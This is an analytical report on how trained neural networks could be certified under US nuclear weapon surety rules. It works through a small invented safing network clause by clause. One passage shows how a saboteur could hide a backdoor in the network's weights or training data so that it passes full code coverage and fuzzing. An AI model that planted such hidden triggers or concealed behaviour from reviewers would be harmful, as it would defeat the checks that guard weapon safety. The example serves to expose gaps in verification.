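# Certifying machine-learning components for nuclear weapon systems: proposed nuclear surety criteria

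## Nuclear surety and learned components

Nuclear surety comprises the rules, analysis and engineering that prevent accidental, unauthorised or inadvertent use of nuclear weapons. In the United States it covers the warhead, the missile or aircraft that carries it, the support equipment, the software and the people who handle any of these. All must be certified before they take part in nuclear operations. The software rules were developed for code that one team writes and another can read. A trained neural network differs because its behaviour comes from numbers that an algorithm has fitted to data. Since about 2020, national laboratories, defence researchers and policy institutes have been working on how such networks might be certified.

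According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorises it and must never detonate anywhere else or for any other reason. Engineers call this the "Always/Never" problem. The two requirements conflict because any switch that blocks an accidental detonation adds a part that can fail when somebody gives a legitimate order. In *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, Jason Weaver, an engineer at the Sandia laboratory, describes a dispute from the late 1950s in which Sandia's designers wanted to add sensing switches to ballistic missile warheads and the Army objected that another switch would reduce reliability.

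Surety certification exists mainly to prevent a nuclear weapon from firing when it should not. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), its purpose is to ensure that equipment does not expose the weapon to abnormal conditions, send it unintended signals, or help someone send it unauthorised ones. A weapon's failure to fire when it should is primarily a military problem, and other tests largely cover it. The two concerns are not entirely separate, because the department asks for maximum surety only as far as operational needs allow.

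An accidental detonation nearly happened in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two bombs fell free. According to Weaver, the break-up and the fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and only the fourth, a low-voltage switch, kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives.

The Defense Department requires "positive measures" (design features, physical safeguards and procedures) to meet four surety standards:

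1. A weapon in an accident, or one that a crew has jettisoned, must not produce a nuclear yield.
2. Nobody may deliberately prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority.
3. None of those four things may happen inadvertently, either in normal conditions or in a credible abnormal environment, meaning an accident condition such as fire or impact that the weapon might plausibly meet.
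4. Weapons must have adequate security.

The department concedes that positive measures give no absolute assurance. It wants them in layers, so that no single failure is enough.

### From a person's action to the weapon

For software, most of this concerns critical signals. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) defines a critical signal as an action or transfer of information that intentionally helps to activate a critical function properly or to disable one for safety. Critical functions ready a weapon for use: authorising, prearming, launching, releasing, arming and validating navigation.

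The following steps for a bomb on an aircraft with a crew of two come from the Department of the Air Force's (2023) wider design criteria for whole weapon systems. First, an authorising order arrives through the command system with the code for a permissive action link, a device that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. Each crew member must then operate a physically separate consent control.

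Once consent is in place, the aircraft sends the bomb a prearm command, a coded pattern unlike any other signal in the weapon system, so that a short circuit or stray voltage should not be able to reproduce it. The equipment that generates the pattern must not store the information needed to do so beforehand, and must erase it afterwards. Inside the bomb, the pattern operates a strong link, a mechanical switch built to stay in its safe position even when an accident wrecks it.

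A mechanical lock holds the bomb in place. Opening the lock requires two separate human actions and is possible only while consent is active. Release requires a further command, and if that command arrives by mistake while the lock is closed, the bomb stays in place. After release, one sensor allows power, which it had been blocking, to reach the arming system, and another checks for the surroundings or trajectory of a real delivery. Once the bomb is armed, a fuzing signal will operate the firing system.

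A safing command returns the weapon to a state in which even the last irreversible action causes no detonation. The Air Force wants the system to send this command when the crew withdraws consent or when a fault could affect the critical signals. Software can therefore breach surety by creating or passing on a signal that nobody authorised, or by failing to send a safing command. Because of the second possibility, making a doubtful component send no signals is not always safe.

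Many parts of the system handle critical signals without endangering safety. The Air Force counts a component as having a safety impact if it can interpret a critical signal, or can alter one so that a function activates wrongly or the weapon cannot return to a safe state. A converter that changes an encrypted prearm message from one digital format to another can do neither, so it is not counted. A neural network that read the same message and decided what to do with it would be counted, because it would be interpreting the signal.

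### Who certifies what

Under the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), the Air Force Safety Center grants nuclear safety design certification, which means it has judged that a design, including its software, meets the surety criteria. The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center runs the overall programme and grants a separate certificate of compatibility.

The Department of Energy is responsible for the safety design, testing and analysis of the nuclear weapon itself. A joint group reviews the weapon against its requirements, the Department of Energy documents the safety certification, and the Department of Defense accepts the weapon as certified.

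Software has two further exceptions. The National Security Agency (NSA) certifies the software it produces for its own equipment, such as keys, codes and algorithms, and the Energy Department qualifies the software in equipment it supplies. The Air Force accepts both without repeating the work, but only if the software is built and run in conditions identical to those of the original qualification, including the processor architecture, clock rate, operating system and compiler. If the Air Force moves Energy Department software onto hardware that the Air Force maintains, the software may still need Air Force certification. Responsibility for neural networks would presumably be divided the same way, with the Energy Department responsible for one inside the warhead and the Safety Center for one in the aircraft's weapon computer.

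### The numerical requirements

Department of Defense design criteria limit the probability that component malfunctions in a warhead or bomb cause a premature nuclear detonation. In normal storage and operation, the limit is one in a billion (1 in 10⁹) over the weapon's lifetime. In abnormal environments, it is one in a million (1 in 10⁶) per exposure or accident. These limits apply to a warhead before launch and to a bomb before it receives the prearm signal.

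Both limits assume that no input signals reach the weapon except specified ones, such as those for monitoring, though people who quote the figures tend to omit this condition. The limits therefore leave out the failure that matters most for software elsewhere in the system, in which an aircraft's computer sends a valid prearm command that nobody asked for.

The Department of the Air Force covers that case with separate limits for the delivery system, which include these:

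| Inadvertent event, in normal environments | Limit | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission of the prearm command | 1 in 10⁶ | delivery vehicle, over the system's lifetime |
| Accidental ignition of a missile's propulsion | 1 in 10⁷ | missile, over the system's lifetime |
| Programmed launch of a ground-launched missile | 1 in 10¹² | missile, over the system's lifetime |
| Release or jettison with the lock closed | 1 in 10⁶ | weapon station, over the system's lifetime |
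| Release or jettison with the lock open | 1 in 10³ | unlocking event |

Each of these limits covers faults anywhere in the weapon system that lead to one particular event, whether the fault is in a wire, a switch or a line of code, so none of them is a software failure rate either. The Air Force requires all certified equipment that interfaces with a critical function to show compliance, but these criteria don't set a separate share of each limit for software. The table gives no figure for the delivery system in credible abnormal environments, where the Air Force asks for protective design features instead.

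The warhead figures date from 1968, when Carl Walske, the defence secretary's assistant for atomic energy, settled how the chance of an accidental detonation should be defined. Until then, some agencies had calculated the chance of a detonation given an accident, while others had also multiplied by the chance of the accident. It was often unclear whether a number applied to one weapon or to all of them, or to a year or a lifetime.

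The numbers were still hard to verify after the wording became clearer. According to Weaver, a new safety group at Sandia soon concluded that too few weapons had been through accidents to support any meaningful estimate. The engineers began studying how parts behave when they burn or break, and some of what they found alarmed them: circuit boards melted and shorted to new places, and impact could force switches closed. This work led to three design principles. Isolation keeps stray energy away from the parts that cause detonation, and incompatibility makes the arming signal unlike anything an accident could produce. Inoperability means that an accident severe enough to defeat the barriers should already have left the weapon unable to work. Weaver argues that such passive features let engineers claim one in a million with only limited non-nuclear testing. The claim depends on knowing why the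 parts behave as they do, which engineers tend not to know for a neural network.

### What a learned component is

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data. A very small one shows the idea. Suppose a factory wants to sort metal castings by two X-ray measurements, the width in millimetres of the largest void and the number of voids. A program computes

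score = (w₁ × width) + (w₂ × number) + b

and rejects the casting if the score is above zero. No programmer chooses w₁, w₂ and b, which are the component's parameters (w₁ and w₂ are its "weights"). All three start at zero, and a training algorithm runs through castings that an inspector has already labelled good or bad. Whenever the program passes a bad casting, the algorithm adds that casting's two measurements to the two weights, and 1 to b. Whenever the program rejects a good casting, the algorithm subtracts them.

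The program trains on a bad casting with a width of 3 and 2 voids, and a good one with a width of 1 and 1 void. It first passes the bad casting, so the three numbers change from (0, 0, 0) to (3, 2, 1). It then rejects the good one, which changes them to (2, 1, 0). In the second round it correctly rejects the bad casting but again rejects the good one, and the numbers become (1, 0, −1). It now classifies both castings correctly, so training stops. The engineers then freeze the three numbers in the finished program.

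The program has learned to reject any casting whose largest void is wider than 1 mm. It does not use the number of voids, because the width of the largest void was enough to distinguish the two examples. A casting with forty voids, each 1 mm wide, would therefore pass. Nobody chose this behavior, and a reviewer reading the code would find only correct arithmetic.

A neural network stacks thousands or millions of weighted sums in layers, with a simple nonlinear step between them, and its training algorithm adjusts all the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. A person can work out the rule from three weights, but in general nobody can work it out from a million. A frozen network on fixed hardware and software is ordinarily deterministic, giving the same output for the same input, but it is hard to predict what it will do with inputs that nobody has tried.

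Older automation has less of this problem. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, by Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, describes early-warning systems that rely on preset thresholds. These systems raise an alert when sensor data exceed a threshold, such as a strong enough heat signature, and at least two independent kinds of sensor agree. They can be wrong, but a person chose the threshold, and a reviewer can find and challenge it.

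Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are at the other extreme. They are also trained networks whose weights developers can freeze, but they accept almost any text and produce open-ended text, often with deliberate randomness in the choice of words. The component most relevant to weapon hardware would be much narrower. It would take a fixed set of sensor readings and perhaps output a single number or category.

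### Where such components might be used

The best-documented uses of machine learning are far from the firing circuit. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the stockpile, has funded several exploratory machine-learning projects. In *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy*, Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues (2023) report research in which learned substitutes for physics simulations ran up to a thousand times faster than direct calculation, with limited loss of accuracy. They also propose using software to screen parts for defects, much as it now assists with medical scans, and comparing data from ageing weapons with a computer model of each one, but both are still plans. For high-consequence decisions, they would for now allow only validated solutions or a workflow that includes a human.

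In nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the network that runs from early-warning sensors to the transmission of orders, statements of intent to use AI are easier to find than actual systems. Saltini and colleagues cite the 2025 testimony of General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who called AI central to modernising NC3 and said that human judgement would remain the final authority on nuclear use. They also note that OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to let cleared researchers at the three nuclear weapons laboratories test its models on research tasks. That agreement is documented, but it does not concern NC3.

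They acknowledge that their more specific claims are inferences, because much of NC3 is classified. They expect learned components to combine sensor data in early warning and to recommend courses of action in decision support. As of July 2025, they thought it highly likely that integration had begun. Their evidence can be thin; for example, they name one Navy data link as a likely place for AI although its contractor does not mention AI.

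Targeting is a borderline case. Saltini and colleagues foresee tools that continually reorder targets as intelligence comes in, which is again inference. The Department of the Air Force protects targeting data inside the weapon system as a critical signal, but it exempts aircraft mission planning software from nuclear safety design certification, reasoning that the operator establishes human intent by entering the data. A learned planning tool might therefore shape what the weapon is told to do without being subject to the surety criteria for software.

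Weapon control is the most speculative use, in which a network would itself generate, interpret or block a prearm, release or safing signal. The NNSA strategy is about designing, making and maintaining warheads, and Saltini and colleagues confine their predictions to warning, decision support and targeting. Still, a network in weapon control would be the hardest to certify, because it would sit directly on the critical signal path.

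## What the current software rules demand and where a trained network fails them

A network on the critical signal path of an Air Force weapon system would come under DAFMAN 91-119, the software manual that the Department of the Air Force issued in March 2020 and amended in August 2022. The 60-page manual does not mention machine learning, artificial intelligence or neural networks. It still covers a trained network, because the Air Force counts as software any external parameters, configuration files and data files that affect what the weapon system does, which includes a file of trained weights.

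A small frozen network can easily satisfy much of the manual. The few clauses it fails are the ones that let a reviewer conclude from reading software that it is safe.

### The edition in force

The Air Force is revising the manual. Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, describes a three-day meeting where more than 80 weapons safety experts, some from industry and other parts of government, worked on a new edition. According to the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), the meeting took place in June 2025 and publication was expected later that year. The new edition does not seem to have appeared, since the Air Force's official publications site still carried the 2022 text in July 2026. Segura lists emerging technology and cyber requirements among the reasons for the update but does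 not mention AI. Clause numbers may change, as *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write* (Catanach, 2025) refers to a section 4.3.1.2 that the current edition lacks.

The surety standards above the manual have changed too. The fourth standard used to require only adequate security, but in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) it requires measures against unauthorised access and unauthorised actions "by physical or digital means". According to the department's announcement, *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, the standards had not changed in substance since 1960, and modernised weapons rely more on digital technology. The new wording takes effect only once the department and the services have rewritten their own rules, so the Air Force software manual still restates the old standard. So does the May 2021 version of the department's safety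 manual, *DoDM 3150.02* (2014). The 2024 instruction still relies on that manual for safety reviews, and does not mention AI either.

### Three levels of verification

The Air Force Safety Center sets the level of review for each piece of software. The strictest level, Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis (NSCCA), applies to software that can initiate, alter or validate a critical signal and to anything that shares its memory. Reviewers must show that the software does what the rules require and that it does nothing else that could violate nuclear safety. They also assume that somebody may have planted a fault, so they write their own tests for sabotage and protect their own work against tampering.

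Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation (NSATE) applies to software indirectly connected to a nuclear weapon, such as code that carries targeting data, supplies navigation information or tests weapon components. Reviewers check that the required functions work and assume that any defects are unintentional.

Both reviews require a team from outside the developer's company or government organisation. The team may not share its test methods with the developer, and the developer may not hire a former reviewer for at least three years. Each review should end with a bit-for-bit comparison, in which the team compiles the source code itself and checks the result against the file the developer delivered. This links the code the reviewers read to the code the weapon system will run.

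The lightest level is regression testing, which the developer usually does after a change that does not alter the nuclear critical code. The tests check that the change has not disturbed the critical signals, and the developer decides how many to run by tracing which sections of code have changed. This tracing works poorly for a retrained network because retraining normally changes all the weights at once.

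Every new set of weights for a network in nuclear critical software would go back through the certification process. The Air Force also forbids "continuous delivery" of such software, meaning frequent small releases that rely on the developer's own automated tests. Developers who are used to retraining a model whenever new data arrive would have to stop doing so.

### A small network to test against the rules

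Suppose an aircraft's weapon computer contains a network that monitors equipment for faults. The network takes eight voltage and temperature readings from along the critical signal path, each scaled from 0 to 1. Each unit in a layer of 16 computes a different weighted sum of the readings and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A final weighted sum of the 16 outputs gives a score. If the score is above zero, the computer sends a safing command.

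The first layer has 8 × 16 weights and 16 offsets, and the final sum has 16 weights and one offset, for a total of 161 parameters. In this invented example, engineers have trained the network on recordings of healthy and faulty equipment and then frozen it. Since the network initiates a safing command, which is a critical signal, it would need an NSCCA.

| What the Air Force asks for | Clause | The frozen network |
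|---|---|---|
| No self-modifying code | 8.4 | Meets it |
| Guaranteed response time for safing software | 8.16.1 | Meets it |
| No non-deterministic execution in safing software | 8.16.2 | Meets it on a suitable processor |
| The same memory layout on every run | 9.2.5 | Meets it |
| Ada, C or C++ | 9.2.2 | Meets the letter only |
| Requirements traced into code and tests | 4.2 to 4.4, 8.2.3 | Meets the letter only |
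| Internal signals that survive two flipped bits | 8.12.2 | Meets the letter only |
| No unused code | 8.15.1 | Meets the letter only |
| Intelligible source code | 4.4.3.1 | Cannot meet it |
| Authorised functions "and nothing else" | 4.6.4 | Cannot meet it, unless testers can try every input |
| A complete list of faults that affect critical signals | 8.10.2 | Cannot meet it |

### Clauses that the network meets

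Freezing the network satisfies the rule against self-modifying code. The Air Force forbids software that can change its own instructions or those of another program, and it wants constants kept in memory that the processor can read but not write. The frozen network's 161 parameters are constants, so they belong in that memory. A network that kept learning in service would fail even if it changed only its data, because the Air Force may field only configurations that it has certified, and the network would differ from the certified version after its first update.

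The Air Force's ban on non-deterministic execution applies only to software that must cancel a critical signal when the crew withdraws consent, or that must issue a safing command. The example network issues a safing command, so the ban applies to it. The ban covers, among other things, random execution and assigning work to processors or cores while the program runs, which rules out some common ways of running a network. A graphics processor may split a long sum among many cores, and because computers round each intermediate result, adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A single core that always adds in the same order avoids this problem.

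The network's timing is easier to certify than that of much conventional code. The Air Force wants evidence that safing software will respond in time under worst-case conditions. For a program with many branches, engineers have to find the slowest path through them, whereas the example network performs 144 multiplications for every input.

The language rule excludes the usual machine-learning tools but not the network itself. Developers mostly train networks in Python with large open-source libraries. The Air Force accepts Ada, C and C++ (and assembly language with special approval), and it forbids open-source code unless the developer has reviewed all of it to the level that certification requires. It also forbids just-in-time compilation, in which the computer translates the program as it runs. But developers need the libraries only for training. After that, a dozen lines of C and a table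 of 161 numbers are enough to run the network.

### Clauses that it meets in letter only

Those dozen lines satisfy the language rule, but they don't show reviewers the conditions for sending a safing command, as code written under that rule normally would. Those conditions are in the table of numbers, which no programmer wrote in C or any other language. Automated tools that check C against industry coding guidelines would report no violations, because the conditions are not in the code they check.

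Traceability has a similar gap. The verification team starts from the requirements allocated to the software, derives safety objectives from them, breaks these into detailed requirements and writes a test procedure for each, documenting the trace at every step. The developer must also trace requirements down to the smallest unit of code, which the Air Force considers typically to be a function. One requirement might be to send a safing command whenever a certain voltage exceeds 32 volts. The developer can trace it to the function that runs the network, and the team can trace it to a test at 33 volts, so the paperwork is complete. In conventional code, a reviewer could follow the trace to a line containing the number 32 and check that no other line overrides it, but the reviewer can't do this with the network because none of its weights stands for 32 volts.

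This difficulty arises because engineers use a network when they can't write down every condition that calls for a safing command. With a complete list, they could program the conditions directly. Without one, the real requirement is something like "recognise faults resembling the ones in the recordings". Testers can check a sample of cases against that requirement, but reviewers can't trace it to the code that carries it out.

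The Air Force manual's clause on internal signals calls for critical signals, commands and system states to take the form of complex bit patterns, chosen so that two flipped bits cannot turn one valid value into another. The network's score is an ordinary number, and flipping only its sign bit turns "send" into "do not send". The developer could add conventional code that immediately converts the score into a compliant pattern. The output would then satisfy the rule, but the calculation before it would have no protection apart from the error-correcting memory that the Air Force requires anyway.

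The network would also pass the bit-for-bit comparison, since the reviewers could compile the C code and its table and get the same file as the developer. For conventional code, a match shows that the delivered file came from source that people have understood, but people have only copied the network's 161 numbers without understanding them. Reviewers could also repeat the training with the same data and settings and check that they get the same numbers. The manual does not require this check, which would be good evidence that nobody altered the weights after training, but not that the training data were sound.

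### How two tests cover every line

The rule against unused code exists because code that never runs in tests may do something unexpected in service. For proving its absence, the Department of the Air Force prefers statement coverage, which measures the share of a program's statements that run at least once during testing. It calls the method "conclusive" for this purpose. The network's program looks roughly like this:

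```
for each unit j from 1 to 16:
    s = offset[j]
    for each reading i from 1 to 8:
        s = s + weight[j][i] * reading[i]
    if s < 0:
        s = 0
    h[j] = s
score = final_offset
for each unit j from 1 to 16:
    score = score + final_weight[j] * h[j]
if score > 0:
    send_safing_command()
```

One set of readings from healthy equipment runs every line except the last, provided at least one of the 16 sums is negative. A set from faulty equipment runs the last line, so two tests give full coverage.

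The function that the network has learned is much larger than those two tests. Each unit switches between zero and a positive value at a flat boundary in the eight-dimensional space of possible readings. Sixteen such boundaries can divide the space into at most

C(16,0) + C(16,1) + … + C(16,8) = 39,203

regions, where C(16,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from 16. In each region the network computes the score by its own linear formula. Two tests reach two regions at most. If a programmer had written each formula on a line of its own, full coverage would have needed a test for every one. The coverage figure also has almost nothing to do with the training: if somebody replaced the 161 parameters with random numbers, the same lines would run, up to the final decision.

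The difference is clearer in a case of sabotage. Suppose a saboteur wants the computer to stay silent when all eight readings are very high, which is when a safing command may matter most. In conventional code, the saboteur has to add a line such as "if the readings total more than 7.5, do nothing". Unless a test happens to produce such readings, the coverage tool will report that part of the line never ran, and a reviewer will ask what requirement it serves.

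In the network, the saboteur sets the sixteenth unit's eight weights to 1, its offset to −7.5 and its final weight to −1,000. The unit outputs zero, and so has no effect on the score, unless the eight readings total more than 7.5. When all eight are at the top of their scale, the unit subtracts 500 from the score and the command does not go out. The lines that compute this unit run on every input, so coverage stays at 100%. The Air Force also recommends fuzzing, which tests a program with random or malformed inputs, but only about one random input in ten million would activate the unit. A reviewer might well notice a weight of −1,000 among 161 numbers, but a saboteur who planted the same behaviour by doctoring the training data could spread it over many weights of ordinary size.

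None of this breaks the rule, because the network has no unused code. But in conventional software a hidden function usually needs its own lines of code, so statement coverage, which checks for lines that never run, also helps find hidden functions. In a network, finding unused code and finding hidden functions are separate tasks, and statement coverage only helps with unused code.

### Clauses that it cannot meet

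The Air Force tells reviewers to evaluate software at the level of its source code. All of that code, including automatically generated code, should be "intelligible and easily audited", and a table of weights is neither. This clause uses "should", while the manual's binding requirements use "shall", but the weaker wording would not help a sponsor much. An adjacent binding clause requires the program office to supply all the data needed to verify full compliance, and reviewers must be able to determine compliance conclusively. Mathematical tools can prove some properties of a network this small without anybody reading it, but the manual describes a different kind of evidence.

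The hardest clause is mandatory and appears only in NSCCA. It requires reviewers to verify that the system performs only authorised functions, only when it receives authorisation, "and nothing else". Reviewers can defend this claim for conventional code because its structure lets them rule out huge numbers of cases at once. For example, if no line that decides on the safing command mentions temperature, the decision is the same at every temperature, and reviewers do not have to test each one. They cannot rule out cases this way for the network, because every reading normally enters every sum.

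They could not feasibly test every input. If each of the eight readings has 4,096 possible levels (12 bits), the network has 2⁹⁶ possible inputs, about 8 × 10²⁸. At a billion tests a second, testing them all would take roughly 2.5 trillion years. With only two readings, there would be about 17 million inputs, which a computer could test in seconds.

The manual accepts exhaustive testing as grounds for an exception in one similar case. Wear-levelling moves data around in flash memory so that no part wears out early. The Air Force normally forbids it in memory that can affect critical signals, because the shifting addresses undermine verification, but allows it if the developer tests every possible combination of addresses. A sponsor could argue that exhaustive testing should also justify an exception for a very small network. However, somebody would still have to decide the right answer for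 each input, and all the network's yes-or-no answers would fit in two megabytes of memory, so there would be little reason to use a network.

The developer must also identify every fault condition that could affect a critical signal, and the verification team checks the list for completeness. The developer can list power losses, memory errors and crashes as usual. But a network can also produce a wrong score while the equipment works perfectly, because the readings are unlike anything in the training data. The Air Force requires a hardware watchdog timer on each nuclear critical processor to help detect software failures. The timer can detect a program that has stopped responding, but not a wrong score that arrives on time. The developer also cannot list the unfamiliar readings in advance with any confidence, because an engineer who knew of one would have added it to the training data.

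### What a successful review establishes, and what it leaves open

Conventional code passes an NSCCA after independent reviewers have read it, shown that it meets its requirements, searched it for anything else it might do, and matched the delivered file to the code they reviewed. Their conclusion covers untested inputs because it rests on the code's structure, but it does not include a probability of failure. It is also weaker than it may sound, and a fair comparison with a network has to account for its weaknesses.

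The requirements themselves may be wrong. The verification team derives its objectives from the requirements that the certification plan gives to the software. If the plan sets a limit of 32 volts when it should be 28, code that correctly implements the plan will pass verification with the wrong limit. The NSCCA team catches some omissions when it searches for unintended actions, because it writes its own list of what to look for, but that list can include only hazards that somebody has thought of.

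Reviewers also miss defects, and the certification process never measures how many. In its guidance, the Department of the Air Force advises that analysis and inspection are generally appropriate for showing compliance, but that methods that run the software are more likely to detect anomalous behaviour, particularly in complex systems. The manual contains no estimate of how many defects a review misses and no instruction for the team to make one, for example by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers find.

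Another gap is that the Air Force does not certify compilers. It asks for mature tools from reputable suppliers, bought without the supplier learning that they are for a nuclear weapon system. The developer and the reviewers obtain their copies separately, but both should use the same tools. If the compiler mistranslates a line, it will probably do so for both, and the two files will still match bit for bit. Reviewers might still find the error by examining the machine code or by testing on hardware equivalent to the real hardware, which the Air Force requires for the final round of testing.

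Reviewing source code cannot prevent hardware from failing in service, so the Air Force requires the software to detect faults as it runs, stop critical signals and return to a safe state.

All these weaknesses also apply to a trained network, because it runs on the same processors, its C code goes through the same compiler, and people decide what to train it for.

### Deviations

A program office that cannot comply with a requirement, or is unsure whether it can, should seek a deviation. The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) describes the procedure. The program manager writes to the command that will operate the weapon system, explaining which requirements the design conflicts with, how this affects surety and what measures would compensate. The command states whether it supports the request, which then goes to the Safety Center's weapons safety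 division. The division can tell the program to comply, to obtain a deviation, or to start changing the system or the documents, so a network could lead to changes in the software manual itself.

The Air Force has three categories of deviation:

- A technical deviation departs from a requirement but gives essentially the same level of surety. It can last indefinitely.
- A temporary deviation lasts 12 months at most and needs compensating measures.
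- A permanent deviation creates a vulnerability that would be infeasible or too expensive to correct. It also needs compensating measures, and the command reviews it every year.

A trained network fits none of the three types of deviation well. To get a technical deviation, the sponsor would have to show that the network is about as safe as reviewed code, which is the point in dispute. A temporary deviation would suit a trial better than a weapon system that stays in service for decades. A permanent deviation would mean admitting a vulnerability on the critical signal path.

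Compensating measures could make the request more plausible. The Air Force software manual describes a small separate device that deactivates all critical functions if it stops receiving a regular "keep alive" message from the main processor. This would help if the network's processor crashed, but not if the network gave a wrong answer. A few conventional threshold checks alongside the network would help more, if they could send a safing command independently, regardless of the network's score.

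The sponsor would then have to quantify the risk, because the Department of the Air Force requires a probabilistic risk assessment of the whole system when a program replaces a safety design requirement with alternative measures. The assessment rates each possible event by severity, from damage to a weapon up to a full-scale nuclear detonation, and by its probability over the system's lifetime, on a scale from one in ten to one in a trillion. The combined risk must be no worse than "high", which ranks below "very high", "extreme" and "existential".

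Software that meets all the design criteria needs no such assessment, because the Air Force accepts full compliance as rigorous enough. A network would need an assessment that includes the chance that it gives a wrong answer, and the software manual contains no method for estimating that chance.

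## What has been proposed since 2020, and by whom

Since 2020, several policy institutes and a Stanford researcher have published proposals that might help replace the clauses a trained network cannot meet. They wrote mainly for officials deciding where to use AI in nuclear forces, and seldom for the people who certify components. A certifier could turn some of their ideas into tests fairly quickly, but other ideas would still need nearly all of the work.

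The existing surety rules show how specific a proposal can be:

- A general principle tells designers what to aim for, such as safety measures in layers.
- A process settles who decides and in what order, as the Air Force's deviation procedure does.
- A kind of test gives engineers something to run, such as fuzzing.
- A pass mark tells them when the result is good enough. The limit of one in a million on inadvertent prearm commands is a pass mark.

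None of the public proposals includes a pass mark for a learned component or a draft amendment to the surety rules. Classified work may include either, but outsiders cannot assess it.

### Choosing lower-risk uses

Herbert Lin, who studies technology and national security at Stanford University, proposed five practical principles in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025). They cover uses of AI that fall between letting a computer decide to launch, which he says nobody seriously proposes, and auto-complete in an officer's word processor, which he says nobody minds.

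The risk of a neural network depends on the forces around it. A country with missiles in vulnerable silos may plan to launch them before an incoming attack can destroy them, so a false alarm is more dangerous there than in a country without such missiles. A certificate for the network alone would not account for this difference, even though the same network could be tolerable in one country and reckless to use in the other.

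Lin also lists six conditions, each of which makes a use less risky. They are easier to judge against a case. The invented network that can send a safing command would meet four of them at best:

| Lin's condition | The safing network |
|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | No: a missed fault could leave a weapon in a dangerous state |
| Industry is pursuing something similar | Yes: factories use networks to detect faults |
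| People have time to review the output | No: the command has to go out at once |
| Engineers can check the output against a clear truth | Yes, on a test bench where they know which equipment is faulty |
| The rest of the system can work without it | Yes, if the designers keep it separate |
| An independent safeguard limits the worst failure | Yes, if conventional threshold checks can also send the command |

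Lin's rule is that a use makes more sense the more of the six conditions it meets, but he also calls the conditions incommensurate, meaning that no common scale exists for trading one against another. Any software critical enough to need an NSCCA will fail the first condition, and a certifier would have no way to tell whether that failure should outweigh everything else or whether meeting four conditions is enough.

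The list is more useful earlier, when a program office is deciding what to try first. Lin suggests predictive maintenance, in which software estimates when a part will fail so that crews can replace it beforehand. A mistake there is usually an inconvenience, and engineers can learn from it before attempting anything more dangerous.

### Using AI to improve surety

McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues at the research organisation CNA studied American, Russian and Chinese nuclear forces for the State Department in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023). They sketched the AI-enabled forces each country might have in about 2035, then asked experts at two one-day workshops how those forces could interact.

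McDonnell and colleagues discuss surety mainly as something AI could improve. Software might detect compromised parts in the supply chain, or help engineers model routine handling so that weapons are less likely to meet abnormal environments. It might also recognise authorised people at storage sites and flag signs of an insider threat. Lin similarly suggests that AI could help with the continuous vetting of people who work with nuclear weapons, or identify them by the way they walk.

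These ideas would put learned components into surety functions, where somebody would have to certify them. McDonnell and colleagues describe two ways access-control software could fail. It could reject authorised personnel, who then could not reach the weapons to carry out a valid order, or it could admit a stranger, which would raise the risk of unauthorised use. This is the Always/Never problem in a single component, and making the software stricter would reduce wrongful admissions but increase wrongful rejections. A surety criterion would have to set an acceptable rate for each error.

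Their recommendations are much more general. They cover specific measures for nuclear operations, wider work on military AI, and basic research into AI's risks. The nuclear measures include "active risk management" by the US nuclear community and agreements with other powers. These recommendations set out principles and outline a process, but they don't specify what any criterion should contain.

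The study's list of failures would be more helpful to a verification team, which has to write down what could go wrong before it can test for it. A review of one component at a time would miss some of these failures. In one example, a country has software that passes launch authority to the most senior surviving leader who can still reach the forces, and other software that distributes launch orders automatically. A malfunction in the first could lead to unauthorised use, with little time for anyone to stop the order.

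Another entry concerns training data, most of which come from peacetime because crises and wars are rare. A network may therefore first be exposed to wartime conditions during a real crisis or war. A test set drawn from the same peacetime records would not reveal the problem.

### Proposed tests

The clearest plan for testing is in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a 2025 memo by a fellow in a part-time policy programme. The fellow wants the government to assess three things:

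- **Fabricated output.** Testers would measure how often a model confidently presents something false, under a wide range of realistic conditions. Public benchmarks would not be enough, because the data should resemble what the model will meet in use, and some of those data would be highly sensitive.
- **Human reliance.** Testers would put the system in front of real operators in conditions close to deployment, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure.
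- **Attack.** Red teams, who play the part of an adversary, would try a range of known attacks on the system and watch how both the software and its operators respond.

These are recognisable kinds of test, but the fellow has generative AI in mind, and not all of them suit the safing network equally well. The network cannot make up a sentence, but testers could count how often it gives a confident wrong score. The reliance test would not apply, since no operator comes between the score and the command. The attack test would apply fully and is close to existing practice, because NSCCA reviewers already write their own tests for sabotage.

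The memo would not help a certifier decide what result is good enough, such as whether to accept a network that missed two faults in 10,000 trials. The restriction to known attacks is another gap, because a saboteur may have invented a new one.

The memo proposes that two Defense Department policy offices, US Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA and the NNSA write the framework together. Strategic Command and the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) would then apply it. The memo also proposes that DARPA and the CDAO join the Nuclear Weapons Council, through which the Defense and Energy departments coordinate weapons and delivery systems. They could become full members or attend a subcommittee, which the council can set up without a change in the law.

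The named participants do not include the Air Force Safety Center, which grants the design certificate for Air Force systems. The fellow deals with stockpile work and NC3, where the Safety Center is less prominent, but a framework for weapon software would need its participation. Otherwise the Defense Department could have a favourable AI assessment that the Safety Center has no rule for accepting.

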